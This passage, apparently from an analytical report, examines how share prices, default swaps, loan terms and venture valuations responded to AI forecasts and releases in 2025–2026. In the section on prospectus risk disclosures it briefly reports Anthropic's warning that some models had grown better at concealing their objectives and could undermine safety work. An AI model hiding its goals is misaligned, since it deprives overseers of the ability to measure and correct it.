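Almost all of the February reaction came on 23 February, a day with two large pieces of AI news. The Citrini sell-off happened that day, and IBM fell 13%. If the window starts on 24 February instead, the maintenance companies' abnormal return shrinks to −0.9% and the financial companies' becomes +0.3%. IBM is one of the eight maintenance companies, and its fall alone accounts for roughly a quarter of their average.

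If investors were thinking only about cheaper modernisation, the financial companies' shares should have risen, because those companies would be paying less for it. Their fall makes more sense as a response to Citrini and Shah's essay, which had described American Express and Capital One, both in Gong's sample, as vulnerable.

Shares of companies that mentioned COBOL and similar terms more often in their filings did not fall significantly more than others. Whether a company sold maintenance predicted a fall better, although that result was only borderline significant. Investors apparently cared about which companies would lose revenue, and a count of technical terms doesn't measure that.

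This method would also miss much of a general fall in software shares like the one in early February. It calculates abnormal returns relative to the seven comparison companies, which include Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow. If maintenance companies and these seven all fell by 6%, the method would show almost no reaction.

### Hacking skill and security companies

Evidence that an AI model can break into computer systems could raise or lower security companies' share prices. Customers may spend more on protection, or they may expect the same model to find and fix their weaknesses more cheaply than a security company can. These effects could cancel out, so an unchanged share price would not show that investors disbelieved the evidence.

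No event study appears to have measured how security companies' shares respond to disclosures of this kind. These shares rose after Amodei's essay in September 2026, but the essay was a forecast rather than a disclosure.

It is hard to separate the effect of a dangerous capability on share prices from that of a useful one, because AI companies often publish hacking test results in the documents that accompany a new model, and investors learn about both at once. A researcher could compare the share prices of security companies with those of other software companies around releases whose documents report a large gain in hacking skill, then do the same for releases that report little or no gain. If investors care about the danger itself, the difference between security companies and other software companies should not be the same in both cases.

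### What had been public beforehand

Relevant information had been public for weeks or years before each of these price reactions. Only two of the earlier items in the table are forecasts. The others are news about AI capabilities that investors could have used sooner.

| Later reaction | Earlier publication | Time between them | Share prices at the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed companies gain after ChatGPT, late 2022 | Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, 2020 | About two years | No known measurement |
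| Nvidia falls after DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek's report of its training cost, December 2024 | One month | The large fall came only in January |
| Software shares fall after Claude Cowork tools, February 2026 | Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses, May 2025 | About eight months | No known measurement |
| IBM falls after the COBOL announcement, February 2026 | Anthropic webinar on modernising old systems, August 2025 | Six months | No known measurement |
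| Zhipu falls after Kimi K3, July 2026 | Release of DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Eighteen months | Nvidia fell 17%; no data for Zhipu |

The pattern is consistent with investors waiting for products, but it doesn't establish that they ignored the forecasts. Cotra's forecast was about the whole economy and gave no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's in 2022. Amodei's was more closely related to the later event, since AI that does office work threatens both office workers and the software they use. But an investor who believed him in May 2025 had to guess whether companies would buy that AI from Anthropic or from the software companies they already used. The Cowork tools made it much easier to imagine companies buying it from Anthropic.

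The table also leaves out forecasts that no product has yet confirmed, and products that arrived as predicted without moving any share price. The forecasts investors believed most would therefore be the hardest to detect in share price changes on release days.

The IBM case suggests that investors can overlook even a product that already exists. Anthropic had been promoting Claude for updating old financial systems since August 2025, yet IBM's shares fell sharply when Anthropic promoted the same use again in February. By then investors were looking for the next company that AI might hurt. Citrini and Shah's essay may have moved prices that month partly because new products had already frightened owners of software shares.

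## Lending terms for AI builders and for companies AI threatens

A forecast of rapid AI progress can raise a company's share price and lower the value of its debt. Shareholders own whatever is left after the company pays its lenders, who never receive more than they are owed. Suppose a company that builds data centres owes $50 and is certain to be worth $100 next year. Ignoring interest, its debt is worth $50 and its shares are worth $50. Investors then read a forecast and conclude that the company is equally likely to be worth $200 or $20. Its expected value rises to $110. The shares are now worth $75, because shareholders will receive either $150 or nothing, but the debt is worth only $35, because lenders will receive either $50 or $20.

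Worried lenders can demand a wider credit spread, lend for fewer years, take collateral that they can sell after a default, or refuse to lend. They can also write stricter covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. Lenders can usually do these things only when a company borrows again. Until then, the borrower keeps paying the agreed rate, and new fears affect only the prices at which lenders trade the debt and the price of default insurance (credit default swaps).

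### What a spread implies about default

As a rule of thumb, a loan's spread equals the yearly chance of default times the share of the loan lost in a default, so dividing the spread by that share gives an estimate of the yearly chance of default. If lenders expect to recover 40%, a spread of 150 basis points implies a yearly chance of 0.015 / 0.60, or 2.5%, and a chance of about 12% over five years.

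Oracle, a software and cloud computing company that is building data centres for OpenAI, reached that level in June 2026. Its five-year default swaps had cost about 30 basis points a year earlier, according to Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*, so the implied chance of default had risen from 0.5% a year to 2.5%. Investors' real estimate was probably lower, because sellers of default insurance charge extra for bearing the risk. The price can also jump just because many lenders want insurance at once. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) described investors buying up swaps on Oracle and CoreWeave.

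The 2.5% covers every way Oracle might default. AI might improve too slowly for customers to pay for the data centres. AI might improve quickly but need much less computing power. A rival might take OpenAI's customers, or a government might halt the largest projects. An investor who gives each of these four causes a yearly chance of about 0.6% will pay the same for insurance as one who gives the first a 2.5% chance and dismisses the others. The price does not reflect the risk of human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the insurance.

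### What lenders said about the builders

Lenders have remained willing to finance AI companies on a very large scale. Morgan Stanley expected the big cloud companies to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025 (fogless, *A century*). Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds and received $129 billion of orders. In August, Alphabet also sold $25 billion of bonds and received about $115 billion of orders, though it had to pay higher yields than before (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*).

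Much of this debt has a long maturity. Traders Union explains that buildings, land and power connections can last 20 to 30 years, but the chips may need replacing every few years. A 30-year lender is therefore relying on the company to keep earning enough to buy several more generations of chips.

Prices of Oracle's default swaps are the best record of how lenders' worries have changed. The table applies the same formula to later prices. Those for March and July come from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, those for October from KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, those for November from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and those for December from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

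| Date | Price in basis points | Implied yearly chance of default | Worry reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About 30 | 0.5% | – |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | 3.3% | – |
| June 2026 | 150 | 2.5% | A much larger debt load |
| 17 July 2026 | 198 | 3.3% | Spending on AI, and competition from Kimi K3 |
| 14 October 2026 | 288 | 4.8% | Profits arriving too slowly to pay the interest |
| Late November 2026 | 356 | 5.9% | – |
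| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 6.4% | OpenAI missing its revenue goal by nearly 20% |

The reported worries were financial. None was about AI causing a disaster or, exactly, about AI ceasing to improve. One worry arose because AI had improved elsewhere. Kimi K3, the strong Chinese model released in July, threatened OpenAI, which had never made a profit and which accounted for half of Oracle's future revenue, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？甲骨文五年期CDS创下历史新高* (2026).

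The rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above junk, shortly before Kimi K3 appeared. According to 赵, S&P explained that it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend before its AI investments paid off. The agency was correcting its forecast of Oracle's spending and may not have changed its view of AI's future. Moody's rated Oracle one step higher, with a negative outlook. Oracle's swaps cost more after S&P's decision, but it is hard to attribute much of the rise to the downgrade, because they closed on 17 July only 0.05 basis points above their March peak and the news about Kimi K3 came in between. On 20 July, the spread was 205 basis points on Oracle's bonds due in 2036 and 263 on those due in 2056.

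Debt also explains the differences between companies better than AI progress does. KSL reported that in October, credit default swaps on the AI investor SoftBank cost 424 basis points. Those on CoreWeave cost more than 1,000, which implies a yearly default chance of about 17%. CoreWeave was losing money and owed nearly $50 billion, and its bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were also at record prices but cost far less than Oracle's. All these companies would suffer if AI disappointed, but those four have large profits they can use to repay their debts.

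In September Oracle had $664 billion of AI contracts, while some of the debt for the data centres it needed to fulfil them traded below face value (Mark, 2026, *Oracle has $664 billion of AI contracts*). Rising interest rates can also push fixed-rate debt below face value, so the discount alone does not show that lenders doubted the contracts.

The price of swaps insuring Oracle's debt more than doubled between June and November, even as forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI almost three years closer. If lenders believed the forecasters and thought faster progress made data-centre companies safer, the price should have fallen unless something else outweighed the effect. An investor could have believed the forecast but doubted that OpenAI would be the company to profit, or that the profits would come before Oracle's interest payments were due.

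### Alphabet's hundred-year bond

In February 2026 Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond that it does not have to repay until 2126. It was the first hundred-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997, according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). Investors offered £9.5 billion for it. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* reported that they accepted a yield of about 6%, only 70 basis points more than the yield on the thirty-year British government bond. Such a small premium might suggest that these investors do not expect an AI catastrophe.

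The bond is weak evidence of that, partly because its distant payments are worth little today. At a yield of 6%, the final repayment of £100 accounts for about 30p of the price, and total payments due after the first thirty years account for about 17%. A buyer certain that Alphabet would disappear in 2056 would therefore value the bond at about £83 instead of £100.

A fear of extinction also would not widen the spread over British government bonds, which reflects only disasters that would ruin Alphabet but leave the government able to pay, such as enormous legal claims after an AI accident. Assuming 40% recovery, a spread of 70 basis points implies a yearly default chance of at most 1.2% from all causes. Even at that rate, Alphabet would have only about a 31% chance of going a century without defaulting, so the buyers did not have to be optimistic about 2126.

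Many buyers of Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond will not hold it for long. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) suggests that they expected to be able to sell it to someone else, and that insurers wanted it because few long-term sterling bonds are available to match their long-term obligations. Nuwan Goonetilleke of the insurer Phoenix Group told City AM that a hundred years was beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon". An HSBC strategist quoted in TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* found it hard to predict AI even five years ahead. He was confident that the industry would survive but not about which companies would lead it.

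By 23 July the bond's price had fallen below 90p per pound of debt, according to 钛媒体's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* (2026). The price falls by almost 15p for each percentage point rise in yield, so a 10p loss means the yield rose by about 0.7 points. The spread had peaked at 140 basis points, and Semafor had put it at 120 when Alphabet sold the bond, apparently using a different benchmark from City AM's. If Semafor's figure is the right comparison, the wider spread explains about 3p of the loss, and higher government yields explain the rest.

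Other reporting supports that division. *Alphabets 100-årsobligation har problem redan efter fem månader* (Colliander, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to the Iran war and the inflation it caused, which hit British bonds particularly hard, and partly to scepticism about AI spending. Hundred-year bonds from borrowers with no AI business lost far more when interest rates rose. Austria's, sold in 2017 at a yield of 2.1%, traded at 58.6% of face value in February 2026. City AM's *Will Alphabet's century bond start a new trend?* reports that Oxford University's was worth less than a third of its price five years earlier.

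### Loans to software companies

Unlike Oracle's lenders, who fear that AI will earn too little, lenders to software companies fear that it will replace what those companies sell. Software companies owned by private equity firms borrow mainly through leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Technology companies had taken out $260 billion of these loans, 17% of the market, and about 60% of those borrowers were in software, according to Fitch figures in Tracy and Azhar (2026). Morgan Stanley estimated that half of the software loans were rated B− or lower.

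In January 2026 software loans lost nearly 3% of their value, and the share trading above face value fell from 47% to less than 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Current Challenges in the Bloomberg US Leveraged Loan Index* (2026). Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026) reports that by 4 February more than $17.7 billion of US technology loans had become distressed within four weeks, meaning that investors priced them as if default was a serious possibility. Other companies were borrowing easily at the time, so lenders were worried about software in particular. The Star's *AI boom triggers software loan meltdown* (2026) describes a surge of new leveraged loans elsewhere in the market, including a weekly record in Europe.

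Few borrowers had defaulted. MetLife's *Leveraged finance asset allocation insights* (2026) reported a default rate below 2% over the twelve months to January on US high-yield bonds, which come from companies with low credit ratings, yet technology companies had the widest spreads in that market. LSEG's *Quantifying software risk in CLOs* found fewer defaults among software companies than in other industries. (CLOs are funds that buy many leveraged loans.) Lenders were marking down loans because of what they thought AI would do later, which is as close as the lending markets come to acting on a forecast. But they could have formed that opinion by watching AI write software rather than by reading published forecasts.

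Loan investors seem to have judged AI's threat to software companies rather crudely. One investor told The Star that the market was selling the largest and most easily traded loans along with the obviously vulnerable ones. Another told Creditflux, in *Software loans face further declines as AI fears persist*, that "very few managers are well versed in what is going on in AI." LSEG concluded that the market had probably priced well-protected software companies too low, while prices for the most easily replaced ones looked about right.

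### UBS's default forecasts

On 2 February the Swiss bank UBS forecast how AI could affect borrowers, including companies that use private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to companies. In its worst case, "aggressive" disruption would push US private credit defaults to 13%, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026). UBS raised the figure to 15% on 24 February, two days after Citrini and Shah's essay described a crisis spreading through software loans. It also raised its worst cases for leveraged loans and high-yield bonds by two percentage points. Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026) noted that private credit defaults were reportedly between 3% and 5% at the time.

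According to Tracy and Azhar's report, UBS expected default rates to rise by three to five percentage points in a scenario of faster disruption, while market prices implied a rise of one to two. Using the midpoints of these ranges, lenders were pricing loans as if that scenario had about a 38% chance (1.5 / 4), assuming defaults would not rise otherwise. The chance would be lower if lenders expected some extra defaults even without faster disruption.

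Lenders were already retreating before UBS published its forecasts. Borrowers had cancelled or delayed several technology deals since late January, and by 23 February no software company was trying to raise a leveraged loan. Yields on the fifty largest high-yield software bonds rose by about two percentage points between January and late March before partly recovering, according to Octus' *Underwriting Software Loans Used to Be Easy. Now Comes The Hard Part* (2026). The same period included the release of the Claude Cowork tools, Citrini and Shah's essay and the start of the Iran war. Just before the essay appeared, the investment firm Blue Owl had stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of its private credit funds. UBS may have added to the alarm, but its forecasts seem to be at least as much a response to falling prices as a cause of them.

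Mike Arougheti, who runs the large private lender Ares, called UBS's 15% default figure "absolutely wrong" and irresponsible, according to Bloomberg's *Arougheti Calls 15% Private Debt Default Forecast ‘Wrong’* (2026). He had an obvious interest in calming investors. But the figure was UBS's worst case, and lenders can't easily use a worst case to set interest rates without knowing its probability. If a lender gives it a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects defaults of 4%, the expected default rate is 5.1%. With a one-in-two chance, it is 9.5%. UBS's investment office still expected direct lending to return about 6% over the following year, according to UBS's *Should investors worry about private credit?* (2026).

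Morgan Stanley's forecast in March was less dramatic and more useful to lenders, because it described what the bank expected. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026) reported that the bank predicted the default rate in direct lending would reach 8%, although AI had not yet hurt borrowers in a "material way". The bank based this partly on software companies having more debt, and less income to cover the interest, than borrowers in other major industries.

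### New terms at refinancing

By July some software companies needed new loans, so lenders could change the terms. The healthcare software company Imprivata had been paying 3 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark short-term interest rate. To extend its $1.33 billion loan by two years, it agreed to pay 3.75 points above SOFR, or about $10 million more a year. If lenders recover 40% of the loan after a default, the increase would compensate them for a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the yearly chance of default. Anthony DeRosa, a UBS banker quoted by Octus, called Imprivata a good guide to what strong software companies would now pay, which he put at 0.5 to 1 percentage point more than before.

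For some weaker borrowers, offering a higher rate was not enough. Cotality, which makes software for the property and mortgage industries, needed $5.3 billion and missed its deadline because too few investors wanted the debt. Investors objected to both its heavy debt and the risk from AI. After several changes to the covenants, the company offered loans and bonds lasting five years or slightly longer, when seven years had been usual for such loans. Several private lenders refused to refinance $2.5 billion for the cybersecurity company Sophos, even at a much higher yield. A banker told Octus that for some companies no rate would be high enough. Raising the rate increases what the borrower has to pay, which makes default more likely.

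Lenders also wanted faster repayment and stronger protection. Software companies typically repay about 1% of a loan each year before it matures, and one investor thought this could rise to between 2.5% and 5%. New contracts were likely to limit borrowers' ability to move valuable assets out of lenders' reach. Octus cautions that many of these changes were still only expected in July. S&P Global had reported in March that private lenders were making much smaller loans and software companies seeking less than $500 million found it easier to borrow.

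A shorter loan suits a lender who thinks AI will soon transform software but cannot tell which companies will survive. Some investors expected maturities to shrink to three or four years. A lender who believed an intelligence explosion would come in 2027 would presumably want an even shorter loan. But it is hard to infer from these terms when lenders expect AI to transform software, because they also shorten loans to companies that owe too much.

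Most software borrowers have not yet had to accept new terms. Fitch calculated that only 0.5% of the industry's leveraged loans were due in 2026 and 6% in 2027. LSEG found that repayments rise steeply in 2028 and 2029, when lenders will already know whether the forecasts for 2027 were right.

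## Venture funding and the financing of AI labs

Venture investors buy shares in young private companies. They can lose their whole stake but, unlike lenders, can also multiply it many times over. If a fund thinks an AI laboratory has a 5% chance of becoming worth 30 times its current price and will otherwise be worth nothing, the fund's expected return is 1.5 times its investment. The fund might therefore invest because of a forecast that it thinks is probably wrong.

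### Private prices and the most optimistic buyers

Suppose ten funds consider buying new shares in a laboratory. Their estimates of its value run from $100 billion to $1,000 billion in steps of $100 billion, with an average of $550 billion. If the laboratory needs only two of them to invest, it can ask for a valuation of $900 billion. A warning then leads the other eight to halve their estimates. The average falls to $370 billion, but the two most optimistic funds still buy at a valuation of $900 billion.

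In a public market, the eight doubters could sell the shares short by borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Private companies usually control who may own their shares, so short selling is practically impossible. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree and can't sell short, the optimists set the price.

A warning can also change the terms of a deal without changing the valuation. Venture investors usually negotiate a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. Suppose a fund is about to buy 5% of a laboratory for $10 billion, at a valuation of $200 billion. After reading a warning, the fund estimates that the laboratory has an 80% chance of being worth $210 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $50 billion. The average is $178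 billion, so an ordinary 5% stake is worth $8.9 billion. With the preference, the fund recovers its $10 billion in the bad case, which raises the value of the stake to $10.4 billion. The fund still pays the agreed price, and newspapers report a valuation of $200 billion. Funds that decline to invest rarely announce it, since they may want to buy shares in a later round.

Employees and early investors sometimes sell their existing shares privately, but the prices can be based on very few trades. According to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), prices in July 2026 implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion and OpenAI $908 billion, but almost no one would sell Anthropic shares.

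Investors' opinions of a company are easier to see once its shares trade publicly. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares at $135 in June. The price rose above $225 within days but was below $152 by 26 June, according to AP's *Sinking AI stocks drag Wall Street toward just its 2nd losing week*. A private company's valuation would not have shown this fall of about a third in a few weeks.

### Forecasts as reasons to invest

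AI companies use forecasts to raise money. SpaceX's IPO prospectus put the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) traces $22.7 trillion of this to an estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026, and treats the total as a ceiling, not a forecast. SpaceX also aimed to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity into orbit each year, starting as early as 2028.

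SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion, or 94 times that revenue. The company was more cautious in its legally required list of risks than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been in public. It warned that the orbital data centres relied on unproven technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

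Anthropic's prospectus included a forecast closer to those of the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Recursive self-improvement also drives the intelligence explosion in the project's *AI 2027* scenario.

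Investors didn't have to believe in an intelligence explosion to buy Anthropic's shares. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, and its November share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If buyers want a 15% annual return for five years and expect the company to be worth six times its annual revenue at the end, revenue would have to reach about $500 billion, which requires growth of roughly 50% a year. That is extraordinary for a company of this size, but revenue had just grown by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown.

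### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that general AI was plausible by 2027, that it would then automate AI research, and that companies would build data centres costing up to a trillion dollars. Unlike many capability forecasts, the essay pointed to things investors could buy, because those data centres would need chips and enormous amounts of electricity. He founded a hedge fund with the same name that year.

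The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to an investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). These figures imply that $100 invested at the start of the year had grown to about $539 by the end of June, then fallen to $188.50 by the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later.

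The fund had borrowed to buy AI shares, and it lost 67% in July alone. It had to sell its public share portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, and its assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. A hypothetical fund that borrows $2 for every $1 of its own would lose 60% of its own money if its shares fell 20%. An investor who borrows too much in 2026 can therefore go broke even if the forecast they relied on is right about AI in 2028.

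Regulatory filings show only part of what the fund bought next. On 30 September it owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power. Smaller holdings included $39 million of Cleanspark, $21 million of IREN, $20 million of Bitdeer and $11 million of Fermi. It also had options to buy shares in companies such as the memory maker Sandisk and the power supplier Bloom Energy. The shares listed here total about $530 million, roughly a twentieth of the fund's remaining assets, most of which were private investments.

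SharonAI's stock fell 58% in October. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $255 million, but the filing shows only what it held at the end of September. In the November letter, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and said that most of today's companies would lose their value before then. He favoured Anthropic and robots, and expected Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. The fund had stopped borrowing.

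The fund is the clearest example of a published forecast becoming an investment strategy, but its size overstates how much money investors put into it. If its assets peaked at $45 billion at the end of June and nobody added money during the year, they were worth about $8 billion in January, and the other $37 billion or so came from rising prices.

### Lab valuations around major warnings

The table shows the main prices from 2026. The prices for OpenAI's March round come from AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026).

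| Date | Company | Transaction | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion private round | $852 billion |
| June | SpaceX, including xAI | $75 billion public share sale | $1.75 trillion sought |
| July | OpenAI | Private sales of existing shares | $908 billion |
| July | Anthropic | Private sales of existing shares | $1.2 trillion |
| November | OpenAI | First $11 billion of a private round | $1.25 trillion before the new money |
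| November | Anthropic | Public share sale | About $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its March round on 27 February, five days after Citrini and Shah's essay. The round later grew to $122 billion at the same pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The essay did not visibly hurt the round, but investors had probably agreed the main terms before it appeared. Citrini and Shah also imagined a future in which AI worked extremely well, which might have encouraged an investor in OpenAI.

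OpenAI's later round is a rare case in which investors' reluctance became public. In October, six weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, the company cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It hoped to raise up to $30 billion, mainly from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the US firm Coatue, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). By 6 November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In early December it was extending what was by then a $20 billion round, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026).

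AI shares fell sharply in October, OpenAI was falling short of its revenue goal, and Anthropic was about to ask many of the same investors for money. These explain the price cut better than the call for a slowdown does, though the call may have contributed. Even after the cut, the price was 47% above the March valuation.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its IPO, above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The sale came eight days after the AI Futures Project's November update. Anthropic was the obvious company to suffer if warnings frightened investors, since its own chief executive had called for the slowdown. The IPO and a private placement eventually raised $119.5 billion, but the valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO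 and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The share price was 12% above the middle of the initial range and the valuation was 25% below what some investors had expected, but neither comparison isolates the effect of a warning.

Google, Microsoft and AMD were among the buyers in the $26 billion private placement, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Google and AMD sell computing power or chips to AI developers, so they might invest to keep a customer growing, even if they were less optimistic about its shares than other buyers were.

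### Safety and security start-ups

Warnings about AI could attract money to companies that promise to make it safer. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining what happens inside AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, raised $80 million in September 2025. Investors were also putting far more money into AI companies of almost every kind, so these rounds don't show that warnings had an effect. A better test would be whether safety companies' share of all AI funding rose after major warnings, allowing several months for investors to negotiate.

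A funding round announced soon after a forecast is not necessarily a response to it. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. It had no product, so investors were relying almost entirely on expectations about future AI and on Sutskever's reputation. News of the round came within two weeks of *AI 2027*, but in February reporters had already described talks at a valuation of about $30 billion.

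### Contracts that depended on general AI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, once depended on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had no rights to technology that met this definition, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system did. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

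A forecast of early AGI should make such an agreement less valuable to Microsoft. Suppose a contract pays $10 a year until someone declares AGI, and its owner discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the owner puts the yearly chance of a declaration at 5%, the contract is worth about 10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or $67. If a forecast raises that estimate to 25%, the value falls to about 10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or $29.

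Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that the payments would be capped and would continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

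These revisions suggest that Microsoft's managers thought the AGI clause could cost the company money, whether or not they believed AGI was close. Even a sceptic would have disliked a clause that let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI.

OpenAI advised its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. An investor who took this literally would pay very little for the shares, since the largest profits would arrive just as money stopped mattering. Investors still contributed $122 billion in March 2026, so they presumably either expected money to remain useful or gave the warning little thought.

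### Catastrophe in share prospectuses

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety work, because its models were writing a growing share of its code and doing more of its research. Some models had become better at concealing their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure.

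The list of risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It contained 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when that company went public, according to a chart in Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length is a poor measure of how seriously Anthropic treated the risk of extinction, because most of the list covers ordinary business problems. Mowshowitz thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

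SpaceX used the possibility of catastrophe as a reason to invest in its prospectus. According to Fortune (2026), the company described existential threats to civilisation as a reason to settle other planets, and said it did not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs.

A warning in a prospectus has legal consequences that one in an interview doesn't. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI argued that the company had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign a statement of what they believed the risks were. Still, companies list many unlikely risks because shareholders can sue if they omit important ones. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered catastrophe worth disclosing, but not how likely they thought it was.

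Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If buyers accepted the lower figure and thought the shares would be worthless in that event, they could still pay $83 for shares they valued at about $92 if humanity survives. With the higher figure, they would need to value them at about $111. A high share price can therefore reflect high expected profits even when buyers think the risk is large.

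Disasters short of extinction matter more directly to shareholders because survivors could sue the company. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that investors may also discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against shareholders' interests.

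### What the largest companies' spending implies

Managers' spending is another way to infer what they expect. Wachter and Wachter argue that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their capital spending. If the managers are not wasting money, this spending should show how much more productive they think AI has become.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace old equipment, a quarter of which wears out each year, so the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies replace a year's worn-out equipment, expand their stock by a factor of m, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

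total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Actual and expected spending comes to $226 billion for 2024, $381 billion for 2025, $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027, a total of $2,452 billion. Solving the equation gives m ≈ 2.7, which means the managers are behaving as if AI had made this part of their business 2.7 times as productive.

The 2027 figure is the least certain, because none of the companies had published a formal forecast for that year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the factor would be 2.4. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so Oracle needs the largest improvement to justify its spending, which fits lenders' worries about its debt.

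A 2.7-fold jump in a small industry adds only about 5% to US output by 2030. That is still far more than the roughly 0.7% that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add to productivity over ten years. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The last column shows how much the safe real interest rate rises after 2030 if investors are moderately risk-averse.

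| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output | Rise in safe real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.18 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 0.37 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 0.55 points |

The average of the three outcomes is about 26% extra output by 2030, but only the 5% in the first row comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents maximum uncertainty, and they cite the wide range of Metaculus forecasts in support. Because published forecasts helped justify that assumption, the larger figures that depend on it aren't independent evidence that managers believe such forecasts.

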